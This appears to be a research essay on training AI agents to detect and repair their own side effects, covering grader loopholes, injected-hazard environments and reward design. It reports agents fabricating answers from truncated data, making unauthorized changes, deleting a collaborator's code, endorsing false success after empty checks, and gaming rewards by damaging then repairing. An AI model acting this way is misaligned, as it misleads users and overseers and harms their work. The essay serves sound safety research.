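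Guessing can also persist when more evidence would clearly help. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained three small vision-language models on games where the agent gathers evidence and then answers. In one game, the agent lifts cups one at a time to find a hidden object. The researchers tested two common algorithms with a reward for the final answer, reduced slightly as the agent took more steps. Average accuracy across three benchmarks fell by 1.0 percentage point with Group Relative Policy Optimization and by 5.1 points with PPO.

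The agents also kept answering too soon. The three models answered without sufficient evidence in 69%, 86% and 85% of all episodes before training, and in 72%, 89% and 85% after training with Group Relative Policy Optimization. Yet across all the methods tested, answers were right 66% to 92% of the time when the agent had enough evidence, and at most 13% of the time when it had the least.

An agent may not learn to look during training, even when looking would help it a lot. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer, or slightly more if it comes earlier. About 10% to 12% of the episodes ended with an early answer that happened to be right, and each of these could reinforce guessing. After 50 updates, 19% to 53% of the groups still contained no successful episode, so the model learned nothing from them. When Sin and colleagues instead scored each turn by whether the evidence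 justified answering, average accuracy rose by 17.1 points.

Noticing uncertainty didn't always stop the models from committing to an answer. The researchers asked the untrained models to list, before each action, the answers they still considered possible. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the list contained several answers, the models still committed to one 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Similarly, a coding agent could run `git status`, see an unexpected file and finish anyway.

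The main difference between these studies and CodeMidas seems to be how easily an agent can earn the reward without looking. In CodeMidas, a model has to rebuild a missing feature in working code, which it can't do by choosing the most common answer. Running the code is a direct way to find mistakes that would lose it the reward. In Arbiter's diagnostic run, a guess earned almost as much reward as a thorough test. In the evidence-gathering games, guesses earned the reward much less often, but they still succeeded regularly, while careful searches often failed.

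The agent's starting behaviour matters too. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained only for accuracy stayed near one tool call per question. Another model, first trained with rewards for tool use, kept making about three to five calls per question when it was then trained only for accuracy. Rewarding success alone may therefore maintain a check that it would have been slow to produce, provided that the check doesn't hurt performance.

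Rewarding task success alone is less likely to teach an agent to check for side effects than to check the requested work. Checks for side effects are probably rare to begin with, and the agent usually earns full reward without them, either because it did no damage or because the grader doesn't penalize the damage.

### Damage that doesn't affect the score

Even graders designed to examine the environment can let unwanted changes through. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested the graders of two benchmarks. WorkArena consists of browser tasks in ServiceNow, a system companies use to manage requests and equipment. Abrich took each benchmark's reference solution and either left out or altered some of the requested work, or added a change nobody had asked for. A separate check examined the resulting state before the benchmark's own grader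 scored the run.

| Change to the correct run | AppWorld | WorkArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| requested work missing or wrong | all 168 runs rejected | 84 of 93 runs rejected |
| unrequested change added | 6 harmful runs passed | all 36 runs passed |

The nine WorkArena runs that passed in the first row were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value by default. So the graders reliably failed runs that didn't do the requested work, but often passed runs that did more than was requested.

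In AppWorld, the added change was a repeat of the run's last write, which Abrich tried on 48 tasks built from 16 templates. In 11 templates, the repeat didn't increase the number of recorded writes, so it probably had no effect. It did add data in the other five templates, which cover 15 tasks, and the grader still passed 6 of them, from two templates. In one of those two, the agent asks coworkers to pay their share of a dinner, and the repeat sends one of them a second request. The tests match each new request to an expected recipient but don't count the requests, so they don't catch the duplicate. After a test for the right number was added, the grader rejected all six duplicates and still passed the correct runs.

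This gap extends to training. Abrich identifies three published methods that train on the dinner task, among them *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which rewards the fraction of unit tests that pass. A rollout with a duplicate payment request earns the same full reward as one without. An agent that noticed the duplicate and cancelled it would earn nothing extra, so by the earlier formula, the reward would not push training toward more such checks or more duplicates.

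Agents do make this mistake. In 29 of the 249 published AppWorld baseline runs in which an agent created a payment request, it sent the same call twice. At least six of those 29 runs left two identical requests in the database. All 29 failed, and in nine of them a test that counted requests contributed to the failure, so AppWorld does penalize duplicates in some tasks. Abrich trained no agents, and the baseline runs come from different tasks than the affected templates, so it is unknown how often the loophole influences training.

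The WorkArena gap has a different cause. A script on the web page sets a flag when the agent changes a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. Abrich planned 84 pairs of runs and could complete 36, covering 12 fields. The grader ran once after submission and passed all 36 extra changes. In a further experiment, the grader ran after every step and caught all 12 extra changes when the agent made them first. When the agent made them last, the grader caught the 4 in drop-down menus but missed the 8 in text and reference fields. Keeping the flag outside the page fixed the problem in a copy of the grader.

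Abrich chose the changes after reading the graders' code, so these counts show that the loopholes exist but don't estimate how common they are. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents themselves make unrequested changes. Its benchmark, SABench, contains 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user authorized. A program replays the changes the agent made, tests whether they achieved the goal, and separately compares them with the list.

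The researchers ran 11 models once on each task, for 2,211 runs in total. The agents achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorized change in 15.2%. Among the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change, and a reward based only on the goal would have given those runs full credit.

That 12.8% includes ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails fit the description. The agent is supposed to ask which one the user means, so any change it makes counts as unauthorized. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the figure falls to 4.1%, with a 95% interval from 2.2% to 6.4%. The lower figure better reflects how often an agent does a clear task and also changes something else.

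Success rates were a poor guide to how often models made unauthorized changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but made unauthorized changes in 23.9% and 7.5%. Both are older models, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Whether a change counts as unauthorized also depends partly on where one draws the limits of a request. Three people reviewed a sample of changes, and they agreed with the program's classification on 72 of the 78 where they reached a clear majority.

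Unlike the formatter's silent damage, many of these changes are deliberate. After replying to a customer about an outage, for example, the agent might add an unrequested comment to the linked ticket. Inspecting the ticket afterwards would only confirm that the comment was posted as intended. A better grader could discourage such overreach, but the agent would learn to avoid the action rather than to inspect its effects.

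SABench's scoring would also be a poor reward for teaching repair, because it counts every unauthorized change the agent makes, even if the agent later reverses it. That makes sense for a sent email, but an agent that restored a damaged calendar entry would still be penalized. Comparing the final state with the expected one would give credit for the repair. Abrich suggests such a comparison as a general replacement for separate tests of each side effect. It would have to ignore timestamps and other details that normally vary, and allow for tasks with more than one correct result.

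## Training environments with injected hazards

Rewards for finishing tasks give an agent little reason to look for side effects, because unnoticed damage is rare and many graders ignore it. Developers can make damage more frequent and let graders detect it by injecting hazards, which are conditions that make an ordinary action fail or cause damage while the environment records what actually happened. Most published environments of this kind make tools fail, and few make the agent's own action do damage, so most of the evidence is about the related skill of handling tool failures.

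### Building one environment

A developer must choose a task, plant a hazard at a known action that changes the environment, record the true state, leave evidence that the agent can reach, and make a matched copy without the hazard.

The task should be one that the agent usually completes when nothing goes wrong. If the agent fails the billing task half the time without a hazard, a lost point is weak evidence of whether it noticed the reformatted style page. The task must also lead the agent to a predictable action. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) specifies a tool for each task and, optionally, some text in the call's arguments, and triggers the fault on the first matching call. Agents still never made the matching call in 118 of 2,100 runs. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that two faults aimed at one tool fired in only 71% and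 74% of runs. A run in which the hazard never fires is an ordinary task, and counting it as a hazard run makes the agent look better at avoiding damage than it is.

The tool's output may be wrong, so it can't be used to establish the true state of the environment. Comparing the final state with that of a hazard-free run is also unreliable. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs by the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. It is safer to save particular files or records before the run and test those afterward. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which examines when coding agents' actions need approval, counts a run as harmful if a protected file is missing or has lost its original content. It ignores build files that the agent can regenerate. The test also has to cover content because, as Mansoor and colleagues point out, a test that checks only whether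 an invoice exists would accept one for the wrong amount.

The developer must also decide which changes count as damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) classes a harmful outcome as unintended if the user didn't ask for it, it violates a normal expectation, a careful agent could have completed the task without producing it, and it came from the agent overgeneralizing, misreading the request or overusing its authority. These criteria are too narrow for teaching repair because they exclude the damage that even a careful agent would cause when nobody could foresee what a command would do. The test should be whether a careful agent could finish the task without leaving the damage in place.

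A matched copy of a hazardous task has the same request, files and tool output, but the action does no harm. Without such copies, an agent could score well by assuming that something always goes wrong. *Shall We Approve?* started from 13 projects with hidden side effects, released by Zhong and colleagues, and gave each dangerous task a matched safe copy.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) match their runs even more closely in *SWE-Shift*. They save a coding agent's run partway through and restore it twice. One continuation proceeds as before, and the other follows a relevant change to the code, the tools or the requirements. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rates of the 17 systems they tested, 67.35% in unchanged continuations and 24.79% in changed ones. Earlier differences between runs can't explain the gap, since both continuations share a history. But the changed runs also had to pass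 extra checks, such as obtaining fresh evidence, so part of the gap reflects stricter scoring.

Training could use the same method. A developer could save the billing project just after the formatter has damaged the style page, and start a group of rollouts from there. Every rollout would face the hazard, and differences in reward would come from what the agent did next.

### Damage and faults

A hazard produces self-caused damage only if the agent's action makes an unwanted change. If a tool merely fails or returns bad data, the environment contains a fault but no damage.

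| Hazard | State of the environment afterwards | Self-caused damage? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tool reports success but does nothing | the requested change is missing | no |
| tool does more than the agent intended | there are extra changes | yes |
| script has hidden side effects | other files are gone or different | yes |
| tool returns truncated or altered data | unchanged, but the agent has wrong information | only if the agent then writes the wrong data somewhere |
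| someone else edits the files meanwhile | different, but not because of the agent | only if the agent then overwrites or breaks the edit |

The hazard in the last row occurs in *SWE-Shift*. In one case, a collaborator adds a function to the Django web framework while GPT-5.6 Sol is repairing a bug. The agent uses the collaborator's function at first, then removes it while finishing the repair. All 39 original tests pass despite the removal.

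Faults and damage also require different checks. An agent can detect a failed update by rereading the record it meant to change, but rereading it won't reveal a side effect elsewhere.

Scripts with hidden side effects are the most direct way to produce damage, and how well those effects are hidden affects what the agent learns. In the tasks that Zhong and colleagues built, some harmful commands are harder to foresee than others. In one task, `make package` deletes the source folder because of an instruction at the end of a three-level chain of scripts. If the agent can easily find such an instruction, training may reward it for reading scripts before running them, which is useful but gives it little practice at inspecting the result.

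### How often agents notice faults

Two studies measure how agents respond when a tool's output is wrong. Kraishan took 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, whose simulated file systems, trading accounts and booking services keep their state between calls, and froze the task set before the trials began. Each trial had either no fault or one of four: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a plausible but wrong return value. The wrong value changed only what the agent saw, not the environment itself. Six models ran 1,920 trials, and Kraishan excluded those in which the fault never occurred, leaving 1,694.

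A language model judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a wrong value, and 26.8% of fault-free trials where the call had succeeded. The 58.8% therefore includes some false alarms. If agents raised false alarms at the same rate in the wrong-value trials as in the fault-free ones, they noticed only about 44% of the wrong values.

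For two of the models, Kraishan added an instruction to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points in one model and 2.5 in the other, but neither change was reliable. An agent can follow such an instruction by only rereading the output. In this experiment, another call would often have helped, because each fault fired only once and later calls worked normally.

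Kaynar and colleagues tested four models on 30 tasks with nine types of fault, using a real file system, real databases and a local web server. Across 2,100 runs with an assigned fault, agents gave the right answer 45.6% of the time, admitted failure or gave no result 37.1% of the time, and stated something false or unsupported in the remaining 17.3%. When results were truncated, such fabrications rose to 38.3%. One agent received only half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

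The researchers kept the affected call the same and changed only what it returned, to separate the effect of the returned content from that of the fault.

| What the call returned | Correct | Fabricated | Admitted failure or gave no result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| a valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| a message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

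Agents apparently see little reason to investigate data that looks plausible. In 91% of the runs where a fault returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once. Repeating it might not have helped, since these faults persisted, but every task had another way to get the answer. Adding a second model to monitor the agents reduced fabrication on truncated results only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor intervened only after a visible error, so in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated results it never intervened before the final answer.

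The studies disagree somewhat about whether reasoning helps. Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found that the reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults. Kaynar and colleagues tested agents with and without written reasoning and found that fabrication rose by 8.3 points without it. Their comparison is cleaner because the models stayed the same, but they measured false answers, whereas Kraishan measured whether the agent noticed the fault.

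Neither study counts how often agents inspect their environment after changing it. Both support the narrower conclusion that agents respond well to error messages but much less reliably to wrong results that look normal. A formatter that damages a style page but returns exit code 0 produces a wrong result of this kind.

### When the reward is fair

An agent can notice damage only if something it can read would reveal it. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, make this a condition for including a test case. They accept a fault only after finding at least one permitted sequence of calls that reveals the truth before the agent uses the false information. With $T_E$ as the step at which sufficient evidence arrives and $T_S$ as the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact, the case must allow

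$$T_E < T_S$$

The benchmark contains 120 such cases, and five models faced them in 1,191 runs. In the hazard closest to a coding agent's silent failure, the agent requests a change to an airline reservation and the tool reports success, but the reservation stays as it was. Reading the reservation again would reveal the problem. The table shows when agents received that evidence relative to when they first used the supposed change, usually by telling the customer about it.

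| Model | Runs | Before first use | After first use | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 83% | 3% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 8% | 80% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 4% | 22% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These figures come close to measuring the habit of checking, since they show how often an agent makes a relevant check after a mutating action. They vary very widely, but much of the checking depended on a cue in the interface. When He and colleagues removed the cue in 115 paired runs with four of the models, the agent reread the reservation in 18 runs, down from 61. None of those 18 checks came before the agent relied on the false success.

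Agents relied on the false success in 101 of the 141 runs in the table. In 57 of those runs the agent never received the evidence, in 27 it received the evidence too late, and in 17 it received the evidence in time. In 14 of those 17, the agent still endorsed the false claim at the end. These look like empty checks, inspections whose output doesn't influence what the agent does next.

For training, whether the agent could have found evidence of the damage matters more than whether it did. If the evidence was reachable and the agent never looked, a low reward is fair, and the rollout belongs in the training data because it shows the behaviour that needs to change. If no permitted call could reveal the damage, a careful agent gets the same low reward as a careless one. The probability $d$ that a check finds the damage is then zero, so checking only reduces the reward by $c$, and training would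 teach the agent not to check. The evidence must also be available while the damage can still be repaired.

An agent can check its work and still be misled by what it finds. In a stress test, *Incident-Arena* (2026) used an outside process to reintroduce a database fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved after a test write succeeded before the fault returned. A reward based on the final state would penalize the agent in these runs even though it had checked, so a hazard meant for training should stay repaired once the agent repairs it.

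Random faults create a similar problem. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen et al., 2026) notes that an agent that always retries looks competent if the fault happens to disappear, while a sensible response earns little if the fault persists. The paper therefore fixes in advance whether an episode requires a retry, requires a different tool or is impossible to complete, though random faults still occur as well. In group-relative training, the same reasoning suggests giving every rollout in a group the same hazard. Suppose an agent behaves in the same careless way in four rollouts but meets a hazard in only two. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so training discourages the behaviour in two rollouts and reinforces it in the other two. These errors average out over many groups, but they slow learning.

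The *Bench2Robust* experiment is also evidence that training with injected faults can work. Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 937 customer-service tasks, with recovery guidance in its prompt. It then completed 26.4% of 402 new tasks that had faults and no guidance, compared with 20.1% for the untrained model. Its success rate without faults stayed at about 64%. The gain is modest and comes from a single training run. None of the nine fault types did damage, since six prevented the tool call from running and three changed only the returned data.

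### A complete hazard specification

In this invented specification, the agent itself damages the billing project. The user has already added a sentence to the style page, so `git status` would list the page as modified with or without the damage.

```
HAZARD: tidy-rewrites-docs

setup:
    commit the billing project
    add a sentence to docs/style.md, uncommitted   # the user's edit
    install "tidy", a compiled formatter           # source unavailable
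    save a copy of every file

request:
    "Add a discount argument to price() in billing.py,
     then use tidy to format that file."

whenever the agent runs tidy on billing.py:
    format billing.py
    if this is the hazard copy:
        format the Python examples in docs/style.md
    return no text and exit code 0
    log every changed file where the agent can't see the log

reachable evidence:
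    git diff docs/style.md

record at the end:
    task_done   = discount tests pass AND billing.py is tidy
    damage_left = the "bad" example differs from the saved copy
    user_kept   = the user's sentence is still there
    other_harm  = any other saved file differs, except caches
    looked      = agent read the page or its diff after running tidy
```

Before using the hazard, the developer should run scripted agents through both copies. Huang and colleagues do something similar. They confirm that ignoring a change leads to failure, that a valid recovery and a different valid solution both pass, and that specific wrong repairs fail. For the billing hazard, with a pass requiring a finished task, no remaining damage and an intact user edit, the results should be:

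| Scripted run | Hazard copy | Hazard-free copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| does nothing | fails | fails |
| completes the task without checking | fails | passes |
| reads the diff and restores only the bad example, if it changed | passes | passes |
| completes the task, then runs `git restore docs/style.md` | fails | fails |
| formats `billing.py` by hand | passes | passes |

The fourth run fails because `git restore` also deletes the user's sentence. A fixed repair doesn't work in either copy, so the agent has to read the diff. In the last run, the agent avoids the hazard without checking anything, which is why `looked` is a separate entry. Otherwise, a rising pass rate might only mean the agent had learned to avoid `tidy`.

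### Frequency and variety

The main reason to make hazards common is that when the agent rarely checks for side effects, few groups of rollouts are useful for training. Suppose that on tasks with a hazard, the agent checks in 5% of rollouts and fails whenever it doesn't check. A group of eight then has about a 34% chance of containing at least one check. In the other groups, every rollout scores zero, so they provide no training signal. If 2% of tasks contain a hazard, only about 0.7% of all groups can reinforce the check, compared with about 10% if 30% do.

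Injecting hazards too often can also impair training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tools return errors at random while training a 3-billion-parameter model. Low error rates made little difference, but at 10% the model learned more slowly and its results varied more. Those errors were visible and random, so a recoverable hazard at a fixed point may be less disruptive.

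In *Bench2Robust*, each tool call had a 40% chance of a fault by default, with at most five random faults per episode. The trained model, prompted with recovery guidance, beat the untrained model, which had no such guidance, by 22.2 percentage points at that rate and by 9.0 points at a 5% fault rate. The advantage probably shrank because there were fewer faults to recover from. The results suggest that training with frequent faults still helps when faults are rarer, although even 5% per call is high for a reliable tool.

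A developer could start with frequent hazards, then add more hazard-free copies of the environments once the agent checks regularly. The agent would learn to check while hazards are common, then learn that most unexpected changes are harmless as hazards become rarer.

The hazards should vary in where the damage occurs and which check reveals it, so that the agent doesn't just learn one command for one problem. If every hazard changes a tracked file, for example, `git diff` always reveals it, and the agent gets no practice checking ignored files, databases or folders outside the project. Rewording the same formatter hazard would add little variety.

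Some evidence suggests that practice on one kind of fault transfers to others. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on altered tool descriptions and other fixed inputs, but not on tools that fail while running. The training still closed about 27% of the performance gap that such failures cause, probably because the model had become more persistent about retrying. Retrying is the wrong response to many kinds of damage, so this result provides little evidence about whether learning one kind of check helps with others.

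### Edits by other people

An unexpected change may come from the user rather than the agent. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed real coding sessions from the *SWE-chat* (2026) collection and found that 59.0% contained changes to the project attributed to the user. *SWE-chat* covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had agreed to the logging. Private projects may differ, and the figure doesn't show how many edits happened while the agent was working or interfered with its work.

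Even with those limits, an environment where only the agent changes files is unrealistic. If agents damaged something in 2% of sessions, user edits would be about 30 times as common as damage. An agent that learned to undo every unexpected change would mostly undo the user's work. OpenAI has simulated user edits in training to discourage this.

It would also be a mistake for an agent to leave every edit alone. Tan and colleagues tested nine models on 200 software repairs while a simulated user introduced code that conflicted with the task. They used an edit only if it didn't solve the task by itself and still made the tests fail after the correct repair was added. The edit appeared when the agent opened the relevant code, along with a message from the user.

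These edits reduced the share of tasks solved by 7.7 percentage points on average, with losses from 1.3 to 16.5 points. Harmless edits, tested on seven of the models, changed the average by only 0.1 points, so the interruption itself didn't cause the losses. In a smaller comparison, four models received the conflicting code without any message and lost between 1.0 and 9.5 points. Of the examined runs that failed on tasks the model had solved without the edits, 63.3% still contained the conflicting code at the end.

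The conflicting edits are deliberately extreme, so the losses don't measure how much ordinary user edits hurt. But a training environment needs both conflicting and ordinary edits, so that the agent learns to read a change before deciding whether to keep it, work around it or ask the user.

The realism of the underlying system also determines which repairs an agent can practise. Kaynar and colleagues initially prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction for 24 tasks with unreadable files, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The agent could not have repaired the permissions in a simulation that returned only a fixed "permission denied" message.

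### Hazards from the model's own failures

*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) creates training tasks from the mistakes a model is currently making, so developers don't have to invent every hazard themselves. One language model examines failed rollouts and describes recurring errors, such as choosing the wrong version of a product. Another writes new tasks that target those errors, based on tool calls that have already run successfully in the environment. The agent trains on the new tasks, and the process repeats with its latest failures every 12 batches of rollouts, adding at most ten tasks each time.

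On customer-service tasks, training on tasks based on the model's failures raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate from 66.4% to 74.9%, compared with 69.0% for reinforcement learning on a fixed set of general tasks. The difference was larger when the model had first learned from example solutions. From a starting rate of 74.3%, it rose to 78.1% with tasks based on its failures but fell to 68.1% with general tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that training an already capable model on general tasks can lead it to repeat tool calls or exploit flaws in the reward.

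The equivalent for self-caused damage would be to compare files before and after ordinary rollouts, find unwanted changes and turn them into hazards. If an agent often runs the formatter on the whole project, the developer could build many tasks and have that command damage something different in each. These hazards should be triggered more often than invented ones because they come from commands the agent already uses.

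*SENTINEL* selects rollouts with low rewards, so it would miss damage that the grader doesn't penalize. It may also miss accidents too rare to appear in the sample. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a few hand-designed stress tests to cover rare cases. For a coding agent, these tests could include a command that deletes files outside the project.

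## Rewarding the agent for finding and repairing its own damage

An environment with injected hazards can record what the agent damaged, what it read afterwards and what it repaired. A developer can base a reward on any of these records, but some of the obvious choices give a higher reward when the agent does more damage, so training on them could reinforce causing damage.

### Four possible rewards

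In these formulas, $T$ is 1 if the agent completes the requested work and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is a bonus that the developer sets.

| What the developer pays for | Reward | How an agent could exploit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| every check | $T + b\,n$, for $n$ checks | run `git status` repeatedly |
| correct detection | $T + b\,h - a\,m$, for $h$ reports of real damage and $m$ false alarms | cause damage, then report it |
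| repair | $T + b\,k$, for $k$ repairs | cause damage, then repair it |
| the final state alone | $T\,(1-u)$, where $u$ is 1 if any damage remains | do damage where the grader doesn't look |

Rewarding every check is the easiest option to program, and it teaches the agent to run inspection commands. But the reward doesn't depend on the output, so the agent has no reason to read it. If $b$ is 0.05, twenty calls to `git status` earn as much reward as completing the task. A lecture at Brown University (2024) gives the example of a robot soccer player whose extra reward for getting the ball can add up to more than its reward for scoring goals.

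The same concern applies to language models. In *LOONGREFLECT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn about directly rewarding reflection, meaning the steps in which an agent assesses its progress and decides whether to continue. They say such rewards are prone to reward hacking, where a model raises its score in a way the developer didn't intend, and may produce excessive or superficial reflection. A developer could limit the reward to one check per mutating action, but the agent could then split one edit into five and be rewarded for five checks.

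Paying for correct detection teaches the agent to find damage and report it. The deduction $a$ for false alarms is essential, because without it the agent should report damage on every task. If the agent thinks there is a probability $q$ that it damaged something, a report gains $qb$ on average and loses $(1-q)a$, so reporting is worthwhile when

$$q > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With $b = 0.3$ and $a = 0.1$, the agent should report anything it considers at least 25% likely. This reward is useful for permanent damage, where an honest report is the best the agent can still do. But when the agent could undo the damage, it still gets the full bonus if it reports that it has spoiled the style page and then leaves the page that way.

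Rewarding the agent for repair solves that problem, since it gets no reward until the page is back to normal. This also gives the agent a reason to act on what it finds when it checks.

Scoring the final state gives the agent the same reward for avoiding damage as for repairing it, and causing extra damage can't raise the score. However, graders overlook parts of the environment, as Abrich found in two benchmarks. The score also provides no training signal when every rollout in a group leaves the damage in place, though demonstrations can help with this.

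### How a repair bonus encourages damage

Suppose the task reward is 1 and the agent gets a bonus of 0.3 for each repair. The agent earns 1 if it completes the task without breaking anything, 1.3 if it breaks something and repairs it, and 1.9 if it does this three times.

This can go wrong even if the agent doesn't plan any sabotage. For example, four attempts at the billing task might all complete the requested work. In two, the agent runs `ruff format billing.py`, which changes only the right file. In the other two, it runs `ruff format` on the whole project, and in one of those it notices the damage and repairs it. The task reward doesn't depend on the style page.

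| What the agent did | Reward with repair bonus | Advantage | Reward with charge and refund | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| formatted one file | 1.0 | −0.075 | 1.0 | +0.15 |
| formatted one file | 1.0 | −0.075 | 1.0 | +0.15 |
| formatted everything, repaired the page | 1.3 | +0.225 | 0.9 | +0.05 |
| formatted everything, left the damage | 1.0 | −0.075 | 0.5 | −0.35 |

With the repair bonus, training discourages the careful command and reinforces a rollout that begins with the careless one. Over many groups, the agent would learn to format everything and clean up afterwards.

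The last two columns show a correction. The environment subtracts 0.5 from the reward when the agent does damage and adds back 0.4 when the agent repairs it. Clean work scores 1.0, repaired damage 0.9 and unrepaired damage 0.5. The agent does best by avoiding damage, but if it does some, it still gains 0.4 by repairing it. Each cycle of damage and repair lowers the reward by 0.1, so the agent can't gain by repeating the cycle, however the developer counts separate pieces of damage.

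The refund also determines how much reward an agent should be willing to give up for a check. By the rule for a single check, with $d = 0.8$, that limit is $0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.096$ in an environment full of hazards ($p = 0.3$) and 0.0064 in an ordinary task ($p = 0.02$). These limits leave out the effort of the repair. Calculated the same way, the limits under a pass-or-fail grader that fails damaged projects would be 0.24 and 0.016, because a repair would raise the reward from 0 to 1. A smaller refund would further discourage the agent from breaking things, but it would also give the agent less reason to check.

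The penalty for causing damage and the reward returned for repairing it must both be based on the environment's own records. If the penalty depended on the agent's report, the agent could avoid it by not reporting the damage. The returned reward should also require that the user's edits survive. Otherwise, the agent could regain 0.4 by discarding those edits with `git restore`.

### What potential-based shaping guarantees

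Reinforcement learning researchers met the same problem long before language models. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting rewards on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal. An agent rewarded for repairs but not penalised for damage could likewise collect rewards by repeatedly breaking something and fixing it.

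Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. The developer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$ of the environment. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future rewards. They proved that adding $F$ leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that any other addition may make a worse policy come out on top, unless the developer knows more about the task.

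For the billing project, let $\Phi$ be −0.5 while the style page is damaged and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The agent loses 0.5 when it damages the page and gains 0.5 when it repairs the page, so damaging and then repairing it adds nothing to the total reward. The table compares this reward with the others. In the first three columns, the task reward does not depend on damage.

| Rollout | Repair bonus of 0.3 | Charge 0.5, refund 0.4 | Potential-based reward | Final state alone |
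| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| clean work | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| damage, then repair | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| damage and repair, three times | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1 |
| damage left in place | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

The potential-based reward is also 1.0 for damage left in place. As Klassen notes, the theorem requires the potential to be zero once an undiscounted task has ended, so the final transition gives back the 0.5 whatever the style page looks like. Because the potential-based reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, it can't give the agent a reason to care about damage if the original reward doesn't.

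The developer therefore has to penalize damage in the objective before adding the potential. One way is to subtract 0.5 at the end for damage that remains and 0.1 for each repair. Adding the potential to that objective produces exactly the charge of 0.5 and the refund of 0.4. The developer chooses the 0.5 and the 0.1 to reflect what they want, and the potential only moves the penalty forward to when the damage occurs.

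That change of timing may not help. If each rollout has a single advantage, only its total reward matters, and the potential has no effect on training because it changes the total by the same amount for every rollout that starts from the same state. It can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to each step separately. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that, for several algorithms that store a value estimate for each action, adding the potential has the same effect as starting with better estimates. This doesn't guarantee that the learner will ever discover a rare behaviour like checking for side effects.

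The theorem also doesn't help much with rewarding the check itself, because `git status` doesn't change the files. A developer could include "changed something and hasn't looked since" in the state and give it a slightly negative potential. A mutating action would then receive a small penalty, the first relevant check would cancel it, and further checks would add no reward. This removes the incentive to repeat `git status`, but finishing without looking also cancels the penalty.

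### False alarms and empty checks

Deducting reward for damage already discourages the worst false alarms. If the agent mistakes the user's sentence on the style page for its own damage and deletes it, the environment records new damage and deducts 0.5. A false alarm that appears only in the agent's final message leads to no such deduction, though the user may spend an hour looking for a problem that isn't there. A reward for accurate reports therefore needs the separate deduction $a$.

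*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) ranks the qualities of good reflection and gives credit for the higher ones only if the basic ones are met. First, the model must be truthful, neither inventing errors in correct steps nor approving incorrect ones. It must then propose a valid correction or next step, because just saying that something is wrong doesn't help. The higher principles call for precise criticism and for real rather than superficial verification, such as deriving a formula again. The method applies to written reasoning, where truthfulness can be hard to judge. The same ranking could be easier to apply in a hazard environment, because the environment's records show whether the damage exists.

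Empty checks, which the agent runs and then ignores, are harder to identify. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* criticises existing process rewards, which pay for intermediate steps, on these grounds. They pay for steps that look like verification without estimating whether those steps contributed to success. Its alternative changes the rollout, for instance by deleting a step or substituting different evidence, and estimates the difference in the result. In simplified form, the credit for a check is

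$$\text{credit} = E[r \mid \text{check kept}] - E[r \mid \text{check removed}]$$

where $E[r]$ is the average reward of continuations from that point.

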